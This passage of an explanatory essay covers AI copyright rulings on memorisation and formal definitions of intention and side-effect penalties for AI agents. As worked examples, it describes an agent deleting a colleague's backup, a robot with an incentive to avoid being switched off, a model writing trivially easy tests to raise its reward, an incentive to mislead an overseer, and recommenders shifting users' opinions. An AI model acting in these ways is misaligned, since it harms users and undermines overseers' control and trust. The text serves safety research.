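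This defence is also hard to combine with others that a developer might want to use. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a memorised work might be fair use in the United States if its only role is to influence the weights that the model uses to write new text. That argument is stronger if the work is useful to the model. But to show that the work is an insignificant accessory, the developer has to argue that the model would be just as good without it. A developer can make both arguments as alternatives, but evidence for Feldman's theory would support the fair use argument and weaken the other.

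### A different result in London

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London had rejected a similar claim. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly on photographs from Getty Images. The training took place outside the UK, so Getty dropped its claim about the training and argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. HLC explains that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that downloading a model could count as importing it. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy, because it had never contained Getty's photographs, and using infringing copies to make something doesn't make the product an infringing copy.

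The Munich court kept to its own view in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, LG München I (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still lets people see or hear it. In The Freelance's view, this directly contradicts the English ruling.

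The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges considered different claims and evidence. Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored copies of them. GEMA had screenshots of ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics.

Both 2025 rulings went to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. In England, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal and accepted, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, that reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. The main question is whether something must contain a work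 to be an infringing copy of it, so the judgment may not address how much image generators memorise.

The Munich court saw no need to refer GEMA's case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and noted that *Like Company* would clarify the law. It may not, because Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions under which he discusses the trained model. The Court could therefore decide *Like Company* without ruling on whether a model can contain a copy.

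### How easily must the text come out?

American courts hadn't decided whether a model can be a copy when Lemley and Cooper wrote in July 2026. They expect the courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Under this approach, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

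The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces once in a thousand tries. If the model contains such a work, it seems to contain the other 999 texts it produced too, most of which didn't exist before. Lemley and Cooper compare this to claiming that Microsoft Word contains *Hamlet* because it has all the letters, when you would have to type out the play to get it. They conclude that the model probably doesn't contain a copy of such a work, although they admit that the memorised text may be far more probable than any single alternative.

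This is a problem for their test. Beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence overall, may find such a text at the first attempt. Two expert witnesses could therefore disagree about whether the same model contains a copy, because one used random sampling and the other beam search. The answer could also change as researchers invent better methods, so a model might become an infringing copy without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer depends on the state of extraction research, and would prefer a rule about what models actually produce.

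*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv and colleagues, argues that extracting a text from a model doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a copy of it. As Lemley and Cooper describe the argument, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognisable image appears only after further processing. Lemley and Cooper reply that in extraction the model itself generates the text, with nothing else reconstructing it, and that careful researchers check that the text didn't come from the prompt.

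Cooper and James Grimmelmann had previously argued, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), that a model has memorised a text if the probability of producing it is too high to be a coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept this as a test of memorisation, but not of whether there is a copy in the legal sense. The developer's intentions are irrelevant to either question.

### Infringing by accident

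People can infringe copyright without meaning to. In 1976, an American judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", and held that this was still infringement. But the infringing copy was Harrison's new song, and his memory of the old one wasn't treated as a copy. If a model's weights count as a copy of protected text, a developer may be liable even if the model never outputs that text.

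A developer's state of mind could still affect liability. American courts generally require a volitional act, and Lemley and Cooper note that a court might find none because nobody decided to make that particular copy. But the developer did decide to run the training that produced it, so this argument depends on describing the act narrowly. In England, Popple and Acton (2026) explain that Getty also had to show that Stability knew or had reason to believe the model was an infringing copy. That requirement applies to secondary infringement, such as importing or distributing copies that somebody else may have made.

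Intent matters more when a court decides on remedies. In Germany, a rightholder can obtain an order to stop without proving fault, but can claim damages only if the infringer acted intentionally or negligently. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages. In the United States, a rightholder can often choose statutory damages, which usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe they were infringing.

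German law also lets an infringer who wasn't at fault pay compensation instead of obeying an order that would cause them disproportionate harm, if the rightholder can reasonably be expected to accept the money. This could be very valuable to an AI developer. Lemley and Cooper say that completely removing a work from a trained model is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and some claimants have asked courts to order the destruction of whole models.

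Developers have difficulty showing that they weren't at fault, because memorisation is no longer a surprise. Carlini and colleagues published a method for extracting training data from language models in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company in December 2023 to say it had opted out of text and data mining, and its lawyers sent OpenAI a formal warning in November 2024. GPT-4 remained available in ChatGPT in Germany until the end of April 2025. Even if OpenAI hadn't expected its models to memorise the lyrics when it trained them, it knew about GEMA's complaint during those last few months.

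Whether a developer can foresee a result also depends on how one describes it. A developer who trains a large model on millions of books can be virtually certain that it will memorise *some* protected text. In criminal law, that degree of certainty would be enough for oblique intent. But the developer may have little idea whether the model will memorise a particular book, and checking every book would be impractical. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of one collection of roughly 200,000 books.

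If a court asks only whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, the answer is now clearly yes. If it asks whether the developer should have expected the model to memorise a specific work, it will need evidence about that work, such as a warning letter or the number of copies in the training data. A developer who leaves hundreds of copies of a famous song in the data has a much weaker excuse than one whose model unexpectedly memorises an obscure poem.

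## How can an intended step be defined for a machine?

To apply Bennett's failure test, we have to know what an actor wants and what the actor thinks will cause what. We usually have to guess these for people, but for a machine, AI researchers can write both down as a diagram with equations and define intention as the result of a calculation. They have not yet agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, cites a leading textbook on multi-agent systems that called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". Even so, two people using the same diagram and the same definition should get the same answer.

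### A diagram of a garage fire

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. A causal influence model of this case has two branches:

- Bob's decision → the insurance payment → Bob's utility
- Bob's decision → the destruction of Alice's car

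An arrow means that the first item directly affects the second. Utility is a number that measures how good the result is for the decision-maker. The model also has equations, such as one that makes the insurer pay if the garage burns down and not otherwise. Anything that varies by chance, such as the weather, has a probability, and a *setting* is one complete outcome of all the chance factors. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does, given what it can observe. Once we know the policy and the setting, the equations determine everything else.

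*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams like this to work out what an agent could have an incentive to observe and what it could have an incentive to control. For instance, a company might want to know whether a program that sorts job applications has any incentive to use the applicants' ethnicity.

The model also makes clear what it means to guarantee an outcome. We override the equation for one variable, such as the insurance payment, and set it to "paid" whatever Bob does. This changes what depends on the payment, but not what normally causes it. So if we guarantee that Alice's car is destroyed, we don't have to infer that the garage burned down. Bennett had to rule out such inferences by specifying which of a pilot's beliefs we may change.

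### Taking away the reason to act

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that you intend an outcome if you wouldn't have acted had your action made no difference to it. This fails for people who have more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, and we can ignore the risk of jail. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so by this definition he intends neither death.

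Their definition therefore uses sets of outcomes. An agent who takes some action intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

- If we fix everything in the set as the action would have left it, some alternative action becomes at least as good for the agent as the original action was.
- The set is minimal, meaning that fixing only part of it would not have been enough.

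Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and planting the bomb is worth 100 to him. If we guarantee only Rufus's death, doing nothing is worth 50, so Louis still has a reason to plant the bomb. If we guarantee both deaths, doing nothing is worth 100 and he has no reason left to plant it, so he intends both. Now suppose he wants only Rufus dead, and that this is worth 100. Guaranteeing Rufus's death would then make doing nothing as good as planting the bomb. The set with both deaths isn't minimal, because Rufus's death alone is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

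Whoever builds the model chooses the reference set from which the alternative action must come. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between two jobs that both pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents, and he takes the first. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. They suggest that doing nothing is often the natural comparison, but accept that people may disagree about the right model.

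An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon has affected that outcome, but not in the way intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended result to be the best one for the agent among those the agent considers possible.

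Ward and colleagues object that this addition gives the wrong answer when the best result depends on luck. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user keeps watching. It can keep people watching by matching their tastes or by showing them addictive content. The algorithm does best when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, and not when it has hooked them with addictive content.

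### Would another action have done just as well?

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The outcome doesn't have to be the best possible one. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, Bob would do at least as well by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still need the fire to get paid even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

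The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. Nobody rewards it for any of these steps. But it intends to get the beans, because if they were certain to be in the machine already, a plan without that trip would do just as well. By the same reasoning, it intends to avoid being switched off, which is an instrumental goal.

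The full definition compares the agent's policy, π, with an alternative policy, π′, from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome only if some π′ satisfies this inequality:

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with each variable in *Y* fixed, in its settings *W*, at the value it has under π]

*U* is the agent's total utility, and E is its expected value, or average weighted by probability. *Y* is a set of variables that includes the outcome we are asking about. *W* lists the settings in which we fix each variable, and the list for that outcome must include the actual setting. *Y* and the lists in *W* must be minimal.

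The inequality tests whether the agent still has a reason to prefer π once π′ brings the same results. It requires π′ to be only at least as good as π, rather than better, because an agent that already has what it wants may be indifferent between acting and not acting. *Y* can contain several variables because an agent may have several reasons, as Louis does. Without the minimality condition, Bob would count as intending to destroy Alice's car, because guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction satisfies the inequality. The condition excludes the car's destruction because guaranteeing the money alone would have been enough.

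Listing the settings lets the definition exclude outcomes that happen by luck. When the user falls asleep, the app keeps running no matter what the algorithm recommends, so guaranteeing that it keeps running in that setting doesn't improve any alternative. We can drop that setting from the list, so the algorithm doesn't intend what happens in it. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that agents never intentionally cause anything they believe they can't influence.

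Even with the minimality condition, the definition can count an effect as intended when it seems to be only a welcome bonus. Suppose the insurance is worth 1,000 to Bob, and he also gets a slightly better parking space, worth 1, once Alice's car is gone. If he loses nothing in the fire, it is worth 1,001 to him. Guaranteeing him the money makes leaving the garage alone worth only 1,000, so the fire is still the better option unless the car's destruction is guaranteed too. Under the definition, he therefore intends to destroy the car. But if he also loses a garage worth 100, the fire is worth only 901, less than the guaranteed money, and the car's destruction is a side effect. It seems odd that Bob's intentions towards Alice's car should depend on the value of his garage.

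### Whose beliefs does the diagram show?

Intention depends on what the agent believes, so Ward and colleagues use a diagram of the agent's beliefs rather than of the facts. In an old philosophical example, a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. In a diagram of his beliefs, the uncle and the pedestrian are two different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way.

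The same approach works for the agent that misread the machine's layout and deleted a backup on the wrong disk. The agent's own diagram has an arrow from deleting the backup to freeing space for the build, so it deleted the backup in order to free space, even though an accurate diagram would not have that arrow.

Some programs may not have any beliefs. A "model-free" learning agent doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, and training just makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such an agent fits a definition taken from Duff, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the result might count as wanting it, and training favours the actions that lead to it. But the paper admits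 that this may be "stretching belief too far". Ward and colleagues also have a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour, and they tried it on trained systems.

Even with an accurate diagram of the agent's beliefs, the definition captures only direct intent. Bob was sure the fire would destroy the car, which could be enough for oblique intent in criminal law, but being sure of an effect doesn't make it one of his reasons for acting.

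### Looking for a path

The arrows alone give part of the answer. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The insurance payment is on such a path, but in the original story Alice's car is not, because nothing Bob cares about depends on it.

They also prove a converse, that for any diagram with such a path, some equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended. Others would not. When Bob gains a parking space and loses a valuable garage, there is a path through the car to his utility, but destroying the car is still a side effect. A diagram without numbers can therefore rule out intention but can't establish it.

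The same path criterion applies to an earlier concept, the instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one variable, independently of the decision's other effects. If that choice would make a difference to its utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the variable. The incentive concerns what agents with the best possible policy could gain or lose, whereas intention concerns why a particular agent chose its policy.

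*Agent Incentives* applies this to a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence what the user clicks on, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by making the user more emotional and so easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this would no longer increase the system's reward.

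### Two diagrams of the lost backup

In version A of the backup case, the agent deletes a colleague's backup to make room for a build. The simplest alternative is to leave the disk alone and wait, in which case the build never runs. Deleting scores 10 and waiting scores 0.

Suppose two engineers draw the case. The first draws the loss and the free space as separate results of the deletion:

- deletion → the loss of the backup
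- deletion → free space → finished build → score

The second engineer draws a single chain:

- deletion → the loss of the backup → free space → finished build → score

We can now test whether the agent intended an outcome by working out what waiting would score if we guaranteed that outcome. If the score rises to 10, the agent intended it.

| Guaranteed while the agent waits | First diagram | Second diagram |
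|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The loss of the backup | 0 | 10 |
| Free space | 10 | 10 |

In the first diagram, guaranteeing the loss leaves the disk full, so the build still can't run and waiting still scores 0, which makes the loss a side effect. In the second, guaranteeing the loss frees the space, so the build runs and waiting scores 10. The loss is then a means, so the agent intended it. Both engineers applied the same definition and made no arithmetic mistakes.

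They could settle some of their disagreement by experiment. If a fault scrambled the backup, the colleague would lose the data but the file would still take up the same space. So the first diagram is right if "loss" means the colleague no longer has the data, and the second is right if it means the file is no longer on the disk, because removing a file does free space. But they can't determine by experiment which of these to call the loss, so the closeness problem returns as a choice of variables.

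Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in the trolley case with a loop, where hitting one person stops the trolley before it reaches five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for the two, but intends the death if the model has only a variable for the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the simpler model suits someone who can't imagine the person being hit and surviving. Bennett's objection to Harman applies here too, since people can easily imagine this once asked.

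If a more detailed diagram included both meanings of "loss", the agent would intend to remove the file but not to destroy the data. Adding detail tends to favour the agent, because it separates the useful part of an event from the harmful part. This gives a developer defending the agent a reason to add detail and the colleague a reason to leave it out.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses a different approach, in which an intention is a solution to a problem about what to do. The problem divides up the possibilities, and on one version of this idea an agent can intend only what answers the problem as divided. If the agent's problem was how to find 40 gigabytes, the possibilities were divided by whether it had the space, not by whether a colleague had a copy of the data. Losing the data would then be no part of what it intended. On this approach, what counts as intended depends on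 the agent's problem rather than on the engineer's choice of variables, which is an improvement if the agent has written its problem down. It also means that an agent that never considers other people's data can't intend to destroy it.

The result also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. The agent in version A could have compressed the project's own files, which takes longer and scores 9. If we compare deletion only with compression, guaranteeing free space makes no difference, because compression would have freed the space anyway and still takes longer. On this comparison, the agent deleted the backup to save time, not to make room, much as the man in the job example took the first job only to impress his girlfriend.

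In version B, where the build overwrites the backup, the natural diagram is:

- running the build → saved output → score
- running the build → the loss of the backup

If we guarantee the loss and the agent waits, there is still no output and the score is 0. If the agent uses the slower network drive instead, it scores 9 with or without the loss. The loss is a side effect in both comparisons, and this time it doesn't matter whether "loss" means the file or the data, because the build doesn't need either one gone. An engineer could get a different answer only by using a single variable to represent the output replacing the backup, so that guaranteeing the replacement also guarantees the output. A diagram with that variable would not show that the build would have worked just as well in an empty folder.

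### Training an agent not to use something as a means

A developer may want to prevent a harmful means instead of identifying it afterwards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method trains the agent to maximise only the reward that doesn't come through the delicate part.

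In their simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the training calculates the reward for each action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them doesn't clear the short path in that calculation, so the agent takes the long path for 1.

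If the agent sometimes moves at random, it may knock the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path because the way is clear. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this is often what we want, because the agent responds to the world as it is without having changed it for its own benefit. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

We can apply the method to the backup by treating the file's place on the disk as delicate. In version A, the training would score each action as if the file were still there. Deleting it would then free no space and score 0, so the agent would compress its own files and score 9. In version B, writing to the shared folder would still score 10 and writing to the network drive would still score 9, even if the backup were assumed to survive, so the agent would overwrite the backup.

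The developer can also protect the wrong variable. If they mark "the colleague has the data" as delicate and use the first engineer's diagram, the agent still gets 10 for deleting the backup in version A, because the free space doesn't depend on whether the colleague has the data. The choice between the two diagrams now affects what the agent learns to do as well as how we describe it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their method still allows side effects. It makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and nobody has a general way to prove this. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The path-specific objective slowed changes in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate.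 But preferences changed even when the system chose topics at random, so removing the incentive couldn't have stopped the change.

To use the method, developers must also decide what would have happened to the delicate part by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, predict how that part normally changes, or assume it stays the same. Beyond a single time step, experiments generally can't measure an effect that runs through only some of the paths, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question.

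### Double effect as a computer program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, try to program the doctrine directly. They write an agent's situation as logical formulas and use a theorem prover to check whether an action meets their version of the four conditions that Mangan lists. They require the benefits to exceed the harms by more than a set amount, and the agent to intend at least one good effect. They also propose a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act, but leave it for later work because it is hard to compute.

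To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in it and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means. The program's results in two trolley cases match the usual interpretation of the doctrine. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. Diverting it onto a track where it kills a third person is permissible, because the two would still survive if the third person didn't exist. Pushing the third person in front of the trolley is not permissible, because without that person nobody would stop it.

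Only the condition on means distinguishes the two cases. In both, the program infers that the agent intends to save the two people, because the programmers included an obligation to save them, and it finds no intention to kill anyone. The condition on means is purely about causes, so it isn't redundant here, although Roughley thought a separate condition of this kind was. The program could therefore treat deaths as a means even for a tactical bomber who never counted on them, which is the problem Roughley predicted.

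Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test is "far from perfect". It works when the victim's presence is useful, as with someone whose body stops a trolley, but it can fail when the victim is an obstacle, because the verdict then depends on how a programmer worded one formula. Suppose the programmer writes, for version A, that the disk is full because the backup takes up 40 gigabytes. Removing everything that mentions the backup also removes the reason the disk is full, so the build can run and the test classifies the loss of the backup as a side effect, just as in version B. If the programmer writes only that the disk is full, the disk stays full after the removal and the loss counts as a means.

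They also outline a test for planning programs, which list what each action requires and what it causes. An effect is a means to a later effect if some action in the plan requires it. In version A, free space is a means because the build requires it. The colleague's loss of the data would be a means only if the programmer listed "no backup" as a requirement for running the build.

Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a similar program called Juno. One example is a smart home that controls the lights when there is a fire after dark.

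None of this works unless the program has access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to kill dogs whenever it can. The two cars may have the same options and even the same utilities, yet only the one that hasn't learned to kill dogs complies with the doctrine. They conclude that we cannot check whether a system complies if we can see only its inputs and outputs. We could ask the system for its intentions, but we would then have to rely on it to answer honestly.

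### When an agent makes several decisions

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the definition can still cover an agent that acts many times. They leave models with several separate decisions to future work. An agent that deletes a backup, looks at the result and then decides whether to start a build makes at least two separate decisions.

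The reason for an early step may depend on a later one. Deleting the backup is worthwhile only if the agent is going to run the build. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's definition of this kind of dependence, in which one decision *strategically relies* on another if changing what the agent does at the second can change what is best at the first. So to say what the deletion was for, we need to know what the agent expected to do next. Path-specific objectives deal with this by assuming a policy for all the later steps.

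Researchers already have a complete graphical test for the separate question of which information is worth having. It covers problems with several decisions, as long as the agent remembers enough of what it knew and did earlier. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) works on the harder cases where the agent doesn't remember enough.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines instrumental goals over branching sequences of choices. It treats a goal as a ranking of the branches, and the goal is *convergent* if an agent with randomly generated utilities is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked branch as a lower-ranked one. Having free disk space might qualify, because it is useful for many tasks. A definition like this describes what most agents would have reason to do, but it can't be used to determine whether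 a particular agent deleted a particular file to get the space.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a single run of a language-model agent as a causal model with one decision per step. An investigator can go back to a step, have the model choose again or force a different choice, and run the rest many times to see how often the outcome changes. In the backup example, this would show how much the deletion contributed to the finished build, but not what the agent was aiming at.

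The most developed extension to several decisions is a training method from Google DeepMind, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, which the overseer must make without looking at how things actually turn out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward over a whole task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to compare the two methods. They prove that an ordinary agent taking an early step has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent trained with their method has one only over the current step.

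The researchers tested this on a language model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests as a means to a high score on the next step. With MONA, the model's measured scores were lower, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

Suppose the agent in version A deletes the backup in one step and runs the build in the next. Under ordinary training, the reward for the finished build also reinforces the deletion. MONA rewards the deletion only according to the overseer's judgement of it, so the agent gains nothing if the overseer recognises a colleague's file and disapproves. But an overseer who sees only a large old file might approve, and the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the file. The method also doesn't help if the agent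 deletes the file and runs the build with a single command, since it can't prevent harmful shortcuts within one step. How the developer divides the work into steps therefore matters much as an engineer's choice of variables does.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to an algorithm's design rather than its behavior. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. Suppose a developer chose a design because it finishes builds quickly. A slower design would be no more attractive to the developer if it were guaranteed to lose one backup, so the developer didn't intend the loss, even if the agent did.

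## How are AI agents kept from causing side effects?

A developer who chose a design for its speed and didn't mean anyone to lose a backup would still prefer the backup to survive. Developers can't prevent all such damage by writing a rule against each kind, because a computer holds thousands of things that a software build has no reason to touch, and nobody can list them all in advance. AI researchers connect this with the frame problem, an old puzzle about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

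In the late 2010s, researchers used small simulated worlds to test general side-effect penalties, which were meant to discourage damage without a list of every kind to avoid. Two benchmarks from late 2026, for agents built on language models, instead compare the changes an agent made with what the user asked for or would have expected. Neither approach requires knowing what the agent was aiming at.

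### Charging the agent for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build a penalty from two choices. The first is a reference state, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The second is a measure of how far the actual world deviates from it. After each action the agent receives

task reward − *β* × *d*(current state; reference state)

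where *d* is the measure of deviation and *β* is a weight that the designers choose.

A vase and an omelette illustrate the aim of penalizing side effects. One agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but also forbid the omelette. With a well-chosen weight, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds, while the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

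The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the reference state. The trouble is that the first irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

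Here *s* is the current state and *b* is the reference state. The sum runs over every possible state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*b*; *x*) is the probability of getting from *b* to *x* under the best possible policy. In another version, *R* also falls with the number of steps needed. States that have become easier to reach add zero to the sum.

A simplified version of the lost backup example has four states, depending on whether the backup still exists and whether the build is done. The agent can always delete a finished build and start again, but nobody can restore a lost backup. The reference state is the one where the agent does nothing, so the backup exists and there is no build.

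| State | Reachable from the reference state | Reachable after the quick route | Reachable after the careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup kept, no build | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backup kept, build done | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backup lost, no build | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backup lost, build done | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The quick route puts two of the four states out of reach, so its deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. The careful route puts none out of reach, so its deviation is 0. If the agent receives the penalty once, at the end, the quick route scores 10 − 0.5*β* and the careful route scores 9. The careful route therefore scores higher when *β* is greater than 2. When *β* is 1, the agent takes the quick route, which scores 9.5 compared with 9 for the careful route. When *β* is 4, the quick route scores only 8, so the agent takes the careful route.

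This calculation is the same in version A, where the agent deletes the backup to make room, and in version B, where the build overwrites it, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the loss was a means to the agent's goal. Path-specific objectives, by contrast, would protect the backup only in version A. The penalty would also apply to an agent that misread the machine's layout and deleted a backup on the wrong disk for no benefit.

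But the formula also allows the value of the build to outweigh the loss of the backup. Suppose there is no careful route, and the agent can only delete the backup or leave the build undone, which scores 0. Deleting then scores higher unless *β* is greater than 20. With a weight of 10, the agent spares the backup when it has an alternative and deletes it when it doesn't, just as the cook breaks the eggs. But the cook's employer wanted an omelette and knew it required breaking eggs, while the colleague never agreed to give up her backup for somebody else's build and might say that no build is worth it.

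The penalty also depends on how the engineer divides up the possible states. Suppose the backup consists of two files, and the engineer records separately whether each one exists. There are now eight states, only two of which remain reachable if both files are lost. The deviation rises to 6/8, and the agent takes the careful route once *β* exceeds about 1.33. With *β* at 1.5, an agent using the four-state description deletes the backup, while one using the eight-state description doesn't. The choice of variables in the causal diagrams had a similar effect, since it influenced whether the loss counted as intended.

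Relative reachability handles copies sensibly. If the agent knows of a second copy and can restore it, all four states remain reachable, so deleting the first copy incurs no penalty. However, the measure concerns what the *agent* can reach. An agent that moved the backup to a folder only it could open would incur no penalty, since it could always move the file back, although the colleague would have lost access.

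### Choosing the reference state

The example compares the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing. Other reference states seem just as natural, but all of them, including this one, can reward behaviour that nobody wants.

One option for the reference state is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, every state in which it still exists is out of reach, so relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. On the shared computer, a similar agent would have a reason to stop the colleague from deleting her own backup.

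Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define an *interference incentive*. An agent has one if, when the reward for the task is removed and only the side-effect term remains, some policy scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

The agent no longer interferes in the sushi restaurant if the reference state is the world in which it never acted, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But this reference state causes a different problem in a second test, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then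 put the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call *offsetting*.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. This prevents offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to reduce its penalty. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase is penalized once, when it earns the reward, and can't reduce the penalty by putting the vase back. But an agent that drops a vase from a tall building isn't penalized when the vase lands, because by then it would break whatever the agent did. To catch delayed effects, a designer can simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips the action and does nothing afterwards.

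Even this doesn't always work. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted. This gives the agent a reason to close the door but can bring back offsetting.

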